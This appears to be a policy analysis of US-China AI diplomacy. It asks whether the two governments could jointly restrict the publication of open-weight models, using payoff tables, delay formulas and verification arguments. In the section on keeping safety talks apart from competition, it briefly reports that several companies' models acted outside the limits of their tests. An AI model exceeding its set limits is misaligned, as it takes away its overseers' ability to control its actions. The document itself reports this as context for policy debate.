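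Pre-release testing would be a natural way to bring up open weights in the talks. But the White House's testing framework leaves out open models, so American officials have no domestic procedure for testing such models that they could ask China to match. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. That would go further than comparing tests, because two governments can use the same test and still disagree about what a developer must do when a model fails it.

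Officials may have discussed open models in private. VOA reports that three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that some of the planned talks would concern the misuse of AI. Misuse is the main worry about published weights.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA did not find this in any of the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese account is more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but Beijing has not publicly committed to it.

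The understanding also does not define its central term. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. The article notes that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must make decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, so it is more ambitious and harder to check. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

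In the same interview, Bessent called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers have reportedly used, according to 聯合新聞網. Some of these are presumably open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. Bessent presented these models as a reason for American companies to stay ahead and did not suggest asking Beijing to stop their release.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but by 4 December no report had appeared that it took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, at the G20 summit in Florida. The topics that The Korea Times lists for a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders include nuclear risks and energy supplies, but not AI.

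### What each government says about limits

Trump has rejected international limits in broad terms. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to watch "some bad elements". In September he had written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. That same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development at the frontier, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

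Trump's words seem to rule out a global regulator or a general slowdown. A deal between two governments about a particular danger could still be compatible with them, since his Treasury secretary was negotiating over incidents and military uses. A ban on publishing certain weights would be harder to reconcile with his words, because it would directly limit what American companies may do.

Chinese officials are less blunt, but their statements also point away from a slowdown. In May the foreign ministry's spokesman said the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance. In Washington, Xi said both had a responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control. According to Financial Express' *US-China talks*, he described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other. In these statements, control is a condition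 for developing AI, not a reason to develop less of it. China's draft export controls fit this approach, because they would restrict the export of large models but not their training.

The two governments' positions overlap on human control and on avoiding accidents. Less helpfully, neither government wants its companies to build less.

### China's offer to developing countries

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization dates from July 2026, a year after the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. At the 2026 conference, the audience for Xi's opening speech included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026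 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The attendance gives an idea of the countries China hopes to attract to its organisation, though it is a poor guide to which will join.

China set out what it offers other countries in an action plan on the first day of the conference. Its economic planning agency and other departments issued the plan. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes the aim as bridging a global "intelligence divide". The plan promises better data, easier access to computing power, help with training specialists, and joint work on standards and security. It also calls for "broader sharing of open-source AI ecosystems", according to the Chinese government's summary. The plan does not bind the organisation's other members, but it shows that China, the founder, wants its offer to partners to include open models.

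Open weights and computing power complement each other in this offer, because a country with few chips could not run a model as large as Kimi K3 on its own. But if it runs the model in a Chinese company's cloud, it loses much of the independence that open weights would otherwise give it.

The organisation gives Beijing a reason to keep exporting models. Its appeal to poorer countries rests partly on the claim that China shares AI while the United States guards it, and each large model that Beijing withheld would weaken that claim. Beijing can also reward membership, because the Ministry of Commerce has promised easier exports for cooperation among members under the draft controls. If China did start to restrict its best models, which anyone can now download, it could offer them to members on better terms.

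### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States leads a smaller group of richer countries. It founded Pax Silica, an initiative on technology supply chains, in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The State Department said at the time that the group was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to apply pressure. It also said the group did not aim to isolate any country.

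On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Ten countries signed it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, the signatories promise to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could pose significant national security risks. They also want to cooperate to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that AI depends on.

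The declaration defines sensitive technology broadly, as including the "goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, and inputs used to produce them". Closed weights would presumably count, so the signatories would be expected to help if someone stole them. Distillation through fake accounts might also count if the partners accept the American view that it is theft. The promise is hard to apply to published weights, because anyone may download them without stealing or smuggling.

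VOA mentions no promise by the signatories to avoid Chinese models, and some might have refused to make one. Developers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built models on Qwen, and both countries can help the United States stop chip smuggling while still adapting Chinese models at home.

Asked about the declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. She also said that Beijing and Washington were still in contact about the leaders' meeting.

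Washington has reason to supply AI to its partners because it asks them to police smuggling and rely less on China, so they need another supplier and will want a dependable one. The June order on Anthropic's models applied to users in all nine partner countries. Washington could try to reassure them with chips and guaranteed access to closed models, which would let it keep control. Open weights would reassure partners more, but China could download them too. The United States therefore has a weaker motive for openness than China does, but still a strong motive to export AI in some form.

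### Can safety talks be kept apart from competition?

In *Foreign Affairs*, Daniel Remler argues that safety talks cannot be separated from competition. The autumn's events provide considerable support for his argument. The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, and the American rule on overseas computing took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, according to *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* in The Straits Times. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures.

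The case for talks can itself rest on competition with China. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

Supporters of a narrow agreement accept much of this and ask for less. Dylan Welch, who wrote the German Marshall Fund article, expected little from the September summit because the two countries have different priorities, politics and business models. He still thought the leaders should start building communication channels before they needed them. By then, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot had all acted outside the limits of their tests, so both countries had seen the problem at home. Kelly and colleagues similarly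 want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before the first crisis.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* focuses more on how the talks would work. It cites a May 2024 meeting in Geneva where the American team consisted of technical experts and the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. It also lists issues the new dialogue has to settle, including the approach to open-source models, China's access to American models and the link to chip controls. All three are commercial as well as security issues, so a dialogue that took up the whole list would soon run into the competition Remler describes.

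China's pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and some other minerals is a modest sign that the two can coexist. Beijing extended the pause on 24 November, days after the new chip rule took effect, though it could easily have retaliated by letting the pause lapse. Cooperation on accident warnings should survive similar disputes, because neither country would lose customers by it. With a limit on open weights, China would lose some of the foreign users it has won by giving its models away, and Remler's argument applies much more strongly to such a limit.

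## Why a joint restriction on open weights is hard to reach

A country that stops publishing weights loses users immediately, but it delays the spread of dangerous capabilities only until someone else publishes a comparable model. That delay is likely to be short if the country acts alone. It could last for years if nearly all suppliers acted together, but each supplier would then have more to gain by continuing to publish.

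### How much delay a restriction buys

Commey treats the arrival of a substitute for a withheld model as a random event that is equally likely at any time. If a source produces an adequate substitute at a rate of λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years. When several independent sources could provide one, their rates add up, and the expected wait for the first substitute is

1 ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) years.

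Commey applies this rule to the ways one attacker might get a substitute, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release. It also applies to a group of developers that publish weights. Suppose, for example, that five suppliers each produce an adequate open model at a rate of 0.4 a year.

| Suppliers still publishing | Combined rate a year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 2.0 | 0.5 years |
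| Four | 1.6 | 0.625 years |
| Three | 1.2 | 0.83 years |
| Two | 0.8 | 1.25 years |
| One | 0.4 | 2.5 years |

The wait grows by only a month and a half when one of the five suppliers withdraws, compared with 15 months when the number falls from two to one. Withdrawing therefore has the most effect when nearly every other supplier has already done so, but by then the last supplier has the market for new open models to itself.

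The calculation assumes that the suppliers work independently, but some developers use distillation to learn from other companies' models. They will progress more slowly if they lose access to those models, so if a supplier that others copy withdraws, the delay could be longer than the table shows. A chip shortage could also slow several suppliers at once, a possibility that Commey's model excludes.

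### Whom the delay affects

A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or distil a hosted model. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a piece of software usually can't. Commey calls the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute λS and the rate for defenders λD. The model then adds up the time for which each group has the capability, with later years counting for less according to a discount rate ρ. Under a restriction, the attackers' advantage simplifies to

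1/(λD + ρ) − 1/(λS + ρ) discounted years.

The advantage is positive exactly when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, the advantage is 1/(0.70 + 0.35) − 1/(0.95 + 0.35), or about 0.18 discounted years. A discount rate of 0.05, which gives later years more weight, would raise it to about 0.33. Commey chose the baseline rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

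The result compares only two groups, so it does not show that release is better. Opportunistic attackers lack the skill or money to find a substitute, so they get almost no capability while the developer withholds the weights and almost all of it once they can download the weights. The developer also can't reverse a release, and defenders benefit only if they turn the model into working protection.

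Commey therefore compares four policies under a wider set of assumptions. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later, followed closely by publishing at once with safeguards, then permanent control, then publishing with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing at once with safeguards is most often the best policy (43.6% of combinations), followed by access for defenders first (31.3%), permanent control (18.3%) and publishing with minimal restrictions (6.8%). These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on how widely Commey lets the assumptions vary. The share for permanent control, for example, ranges from 7.7% to 32.3%.

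The United States and China can both train capable models, so a joint restriction would do little to stop either from having them. It would mainly affect criminals, armed groups and countries that cannot train their own. The two governments share an interest in keeping dangerous models from criminals and armed groups. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said they would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings.

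### The open-weight paradox

Gomes argues that a restriction may move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it, and calls this the open-weight paradox. If people lose access to open weights and have no supervised alternative, he expects some to find informal copies and others to rely more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers not bound by Western rules. Governments would then see less of what these users do.

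His evidence includes the smuggling of chips after the United States imposed controls in 2022 and the spread of programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which let people run compressed models on their own computers. He also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees at their organisation were using prohibited public AI tools.

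This is good evidence that people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show that restrictions leave total risk unchanged. Employees who use a forbidden chatbot at work are not the people governments fear most. A restriction can also reduce dangerous use overall even if it makes some of the remaining use harder to see.

Gomes's objection also depends on which other models users could switch to. If only the United States restricted its open models, users could switch to Qwen or Kimi the same day. If China restricted its models too, users would be left with older weights and weaker models from other countries. The objection is therefore stronger against a ban by one country than against a joint restriction, and Gomes says that no single jurisdiction is likely to contain the spread of open models. However, a joint restriction is much harder to negotiate.

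### What each government gains by publishing

Whether the two governments could agree depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns numbers to a similar choice, in which two countries decide whether to pause AI development. Each country gets 2.5 if both hold back, 1.0 if neither does, 3.2 if it alone goes ahead and 0.6 if it alone holds back. Gan chose these values for illustration, and for the basic choice only their order matters. Applied to the publication of weights, with the American result first in each cell, they give this table:

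| Publishing always pays | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States withholds** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **United States publishes** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The United States does better by publishing model weights whether China withholds its own (a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5) or publishes them (1.0 instead of 0.6). China faces the same choice, so both publish and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both withheld.

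Suppose a country that publishes alone gets 2.0 instead of 3.2, perhaps because criminals would also use the model against its own banks.

| Restraint pays if matched | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States withholds** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 2.0 |
| **United States publishes** | 2.0, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country now prefers to withhold if it expects the other to do so, and to publish if it doesn't. What they need is assurance. If p is the chance that China withholds, the United States should withhold when

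2.5p + 0.6(1 − p) > 2.0p + 1.0(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 44%. With these numbers, a government does not have to be certain of the other's restraint, but it needs some reason to expect it.

For most models, the evidence fits the table in which publishing is always the better choice. Chinese companies have won foreign users by giving models away, and the Trump administration wants American open models to win those users back. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that some officials in Washington considered restricting open-weight models in the summer of 2026, but technology companies objected. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that on 23 July, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, signed a statement backing open-source models with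 "strong security assurance".

Even this table may be too optimistic, because it ranks mutual restraint above mutual publishing for both governments. Chinese officials might prefer that everyone publish, since Chinese companies do well under those conditions. Some American officials might too, if they expect American models to catch up. If either government does prefer mutual publishing, a joint restriction would not benefit both, and better monitoring would not change that.

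The table in which both states benefit from matching each other's restraint fits dangerous cyber capabilities better. China's draft would prohibit exports of some AI that writes malicious code, and developers in both countries have begun to hold back such capabilities. The Center for American Progress also quotes Anthropic and OpenAI supporting coordinated pacing of AI development, with Anthropic asking for a mechanism that outsiders can verify. These statements are weaker evidence because they come from companies rather than states and concern the speed of development, not the release of weights.

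Monitoring can sometimes make restraint pay where it otherwise would not. In Gan's model of a pause, a country that secretly goes ahead expects 3.2, but it gets only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes development as well. If the chance of discovery is 32%, cheating brings on average

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5,

which is no better than restraint. Each country would pay for this monitoring only while it cost less than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. Both could still end up racing, because neither wants to hold back alone.

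### Obstacles and possible answers

Even if both governments wanted a restriction, it would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model of when companies publish their models, finds that a company has more reason to stay closed when its lead over the best open alternatives is larger. American companies, which already keep their best models private, would therefore lose little from a limit on publishing the strongest weights. Chinese companies would lose one of their main ways of attracting foreign customers.

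The United States could compensate China for accepting a restriction, for example with easier access to chips, but it has recently tightened the rules on overseas computing. Even without a deal, the gap between what the two countries would give up may shrink. Alibaba already sells its best models through its own cloud, and Moonshot could license a private model to foreign hosts. If Chinese companies earn more this way, a limit on publishing weights would cost them less.

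A deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind Mistral or the developers in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, who could fill the gap and gain users. However, they trail the best Chinese open models, so they would probably take longer to produce a substitute at the frontier than the illustrative rate of 0.4 a year suggests. Gan cites work by Axelrod and Keohane that finds cooperation easier with few players. The two largest producers could therefore begin on their own, but would eventually have to offer the others something to join.

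#### Checking compliance

Verifying a restriction on open weights is unusual because the forbidden act, releasing the weights, is public. A country might hide a training run, but it can hardly hide a leading model that thousands of people are downloading. Responding to a violation is harder. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty, which separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating matters, and responding in time. Once weights are published, other governments can usually do the first two, but they cannot undo the release.

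The other parties to an agreement can punish a breach by letting their own companies publish weights too. This response would be quick, because the companies may have finished models ready, and it would remove much of the cheater's commercial advantage. The threat might therefore deter a government that wants customers for its companies' models, but carrying it out would put more dangerous weights into circulation, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

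A government could also deny breaking the agreement. If an anonymous account posted a company's weights, the company could say someone had stolen them, and other countries might be unable to prove otherwise. An agreement would therefore have to cover the security of withheld weights as well as their deliberate release.

How easily states could check compliance from a model's published files depends on what the restriction limits. A limit on size is easy to check because anyone can count the model's parameters. A limit on compute is harder to check because the files do not show how much the developer used, and outsiders can only estimate it. Outsiders can test the model's capabilities, but they would first have to fine-tune it the way an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

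Checks before release would avoid most of these problems, but they require a developer to let outsiders examine an unpublished model. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Open weights ease this problem somewhat, because a company that intends to publish its model next month reveals little by showing it to inspectors now. But if the model fails the test and has to stay private, the inspectors will have seen something the company wants to protect.

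#### Agreeing on a limit that lasts

The two governments would also have to agree on which models are too dangerous, and each could favour a measure that suits its own companies. China's draft contains two fixed limits. The parameter limit would cover Kimi K3 but not the American Inkling, and the training compute limit would cover no known Chinese model.

A limit based on added risk would be fairer in principle but harder to apply. Zhang notes that judging added risk requires agreement on what people could already do without the new model, which is often difficult to establish. He also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

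The United States and China would probably do best to agree on tests before agreeing on limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would benefit from sharing tests and safeguards. It says the United States may lead in developing them, while China has four years of experience in making companies register and test their models. Shared results would narrow the disagreement to how much risk to accept.

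Falling costs would weaken any agreement over time. Gomes cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, computing power that costs $100 million today would cost about $34 million in three years, so more companies and countries could afford to train a model that only a few can train now.

Gan finds a related problem with the agreement to pause development, which becomes harder to sustain over time. In Gan's example, a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months of secret development to catch up with a paused leader. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, catching up would take 8.6 months if the follower began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two. Each country then has less time to respond to cheating and needs more monitoring to deter it. After about 19 months, that monitoring would cost more than cooperation is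 worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months.

A temporary restriction can still be useful. If a model's main danger is that it finds flaws in existing software, companies can use the delay to repair those flaws. The governments could then raise the limit and let developers publish the model. This works less well for biological weapons, because nobody can remove people's vulnerability to them the way companies can repair software. Limits on models with knowledge of such weapons would have to last longer, and cheaper training would make those limits harder to maintain.

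### The case against pessimism

Kristy Loke, a research fellow, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, make the most direct case that the United States and China could cooperate on open weights. In The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), they argue that researchers anywhere can inspect a published model, so neither government has to take the other's word or inspect its data centres. Both governments also want open models to flourish, and both have a reason to prevent a serious incident, which could turn the public in both countries against those models.

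Loke and Casper find that Chinese and American practices have more in common than many people assume. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-linked think tank tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks, much as CAISI does in the United States. They accept that either government might use safety standards to hurt the other's companies. Their argument is more convincing for common standards than for a broad restriction, because governments that value open models will be reluctant to stop their release.

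Others are more doubtful. Daniel Remler thinks safety talks cannot be separated from competition. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* says neither country is likely to give up dangerous uses of AI that have military or intelligence value, such as finding unknown software flaws to exploit.

That is a good reason to doubt a ban on the capability itself, but a weaker one to doubt a ban on publishing it. The two countries could keep their best cyber tools while agreeing not to give them to everyone else. The nuclear powers that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly kept their weapons and promised not to transfer them to others. Such a deal would suit the intelligence services better than open release does, although other countries would have reason to resent it.

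The strongest evidence for optimism is that companies in both countries already withhold some cyber capability without an agreement. Anthropic limits access to Mythos. In October 2026 Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training material but kept the model's general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Chinese officials also seem to be moving in this direction. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that China's economic planning agency said in November it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

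An agreement would not need many participants to cover most frontier AI development, because few companies can train a leading model and most of the computing power is in two countries. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing performance of the largest AI clusters.

These points make a narrow agreement plausible, but they don't show that a broad one is near. Companies can reverse their restraint whenever a competitor does better without it. Moonshot's promise is also modest. On its internal cyber test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its open models' cyber skills but did not stop it. Nobody outside the company has verified the results.

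### Three narrower agreements

The two governments could begin with narrower measures than a general limit on publication. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that they disagree about the role of bodies such as the United Nations and the values that AI rules should reflect, and it suggests a list of bilateral measures instead. Their reported understanding on human control of military AI shows that they can agree on a narrow subject.

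| Design | What both countries would do | How they could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tests | Test a model for dangerous skills before its developer publishes the weights | Repeat the tests on the published model | Each may set a low standard for its own companies |
| Delay for defenders | Give selected defenders the model some time before publication | Compare the dates of access and publication | Attackers may find a substitute before defenders finish |
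| Capability-specific limit | Withhold weights that exceed an agreed level of skill in a dangerous area | Test the published model, including after fine-tuning | Dangerous skills overlap with useful ones |

Matching tests would require the smallest commitment from the two governments, which could run the tests without agreeing in advance to block a release. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* proposes a stricter version. American cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would host foreign open models only if the models passed American safety tests, and China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

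This would give Chinese developers a reason to take part, since they want American customers. But people could still download a rejected model from ModelScope, and Beijing would probably object if only foreign models had to pass. The White House has shown little interest in mandatory tests. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and quickly become obsolete, according to The Straits Times.

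**A delay for defenders** would let companies publish eventually, so China would give up less than under a permanent limit. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a temporary gap in capability improves welfare, while immediate publication leads to a race in which each side has to keep improving to stay level. The model uses elicited rather than measured AI capabilities, so the result is a reason to consider a delay but doesn't show how long it should be.

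Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes its work before an attacker finds a substitute and before the weights become public. If μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and τ is the length of the delay in years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

At Commey's baseline rates, defenders need almost five months on average to finish. A two-week delay, about as long as Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for extra safety work, gives them a 9% chance of finishing first. A six-month delay gives them a chance of about 60%. Even an unlimited delay gives them only 72%, because attackers may find a substitute in the meantime. The real rates are unknown, but a delay of a few weeks is unlikely to help much unless the defenders are very quick.

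The two countries would also have to choose which defenders get early access. If an American company gave it only to American banks and software companies, Chinese banks would get no protection from the delay, and the same would be true in reverse. Exchanging access would solve this, but each government would worry that the other's defenders included spies.

**A limit on particular capabilities** would target the danger most directly and still let developers publish most open models, including those for translation, customer service and ordinary programming. But dangerous skills are hard to separate from useful ones, as the score of K3.1 Pro suggests. Officials would have to set a threshold score on an agreed test and keep some of the questions secret, so that developers could not train their models to score just below it.

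Moonshot's promise could be a starting point for a joint restriction. It depends on what others have already published, so it restrains Moonshot only until a competitor releases something stronger. If every developer in both countries made the same promise and kept it, nobody would publish the first model to exceed the current level, and the promise would become a shared limit.
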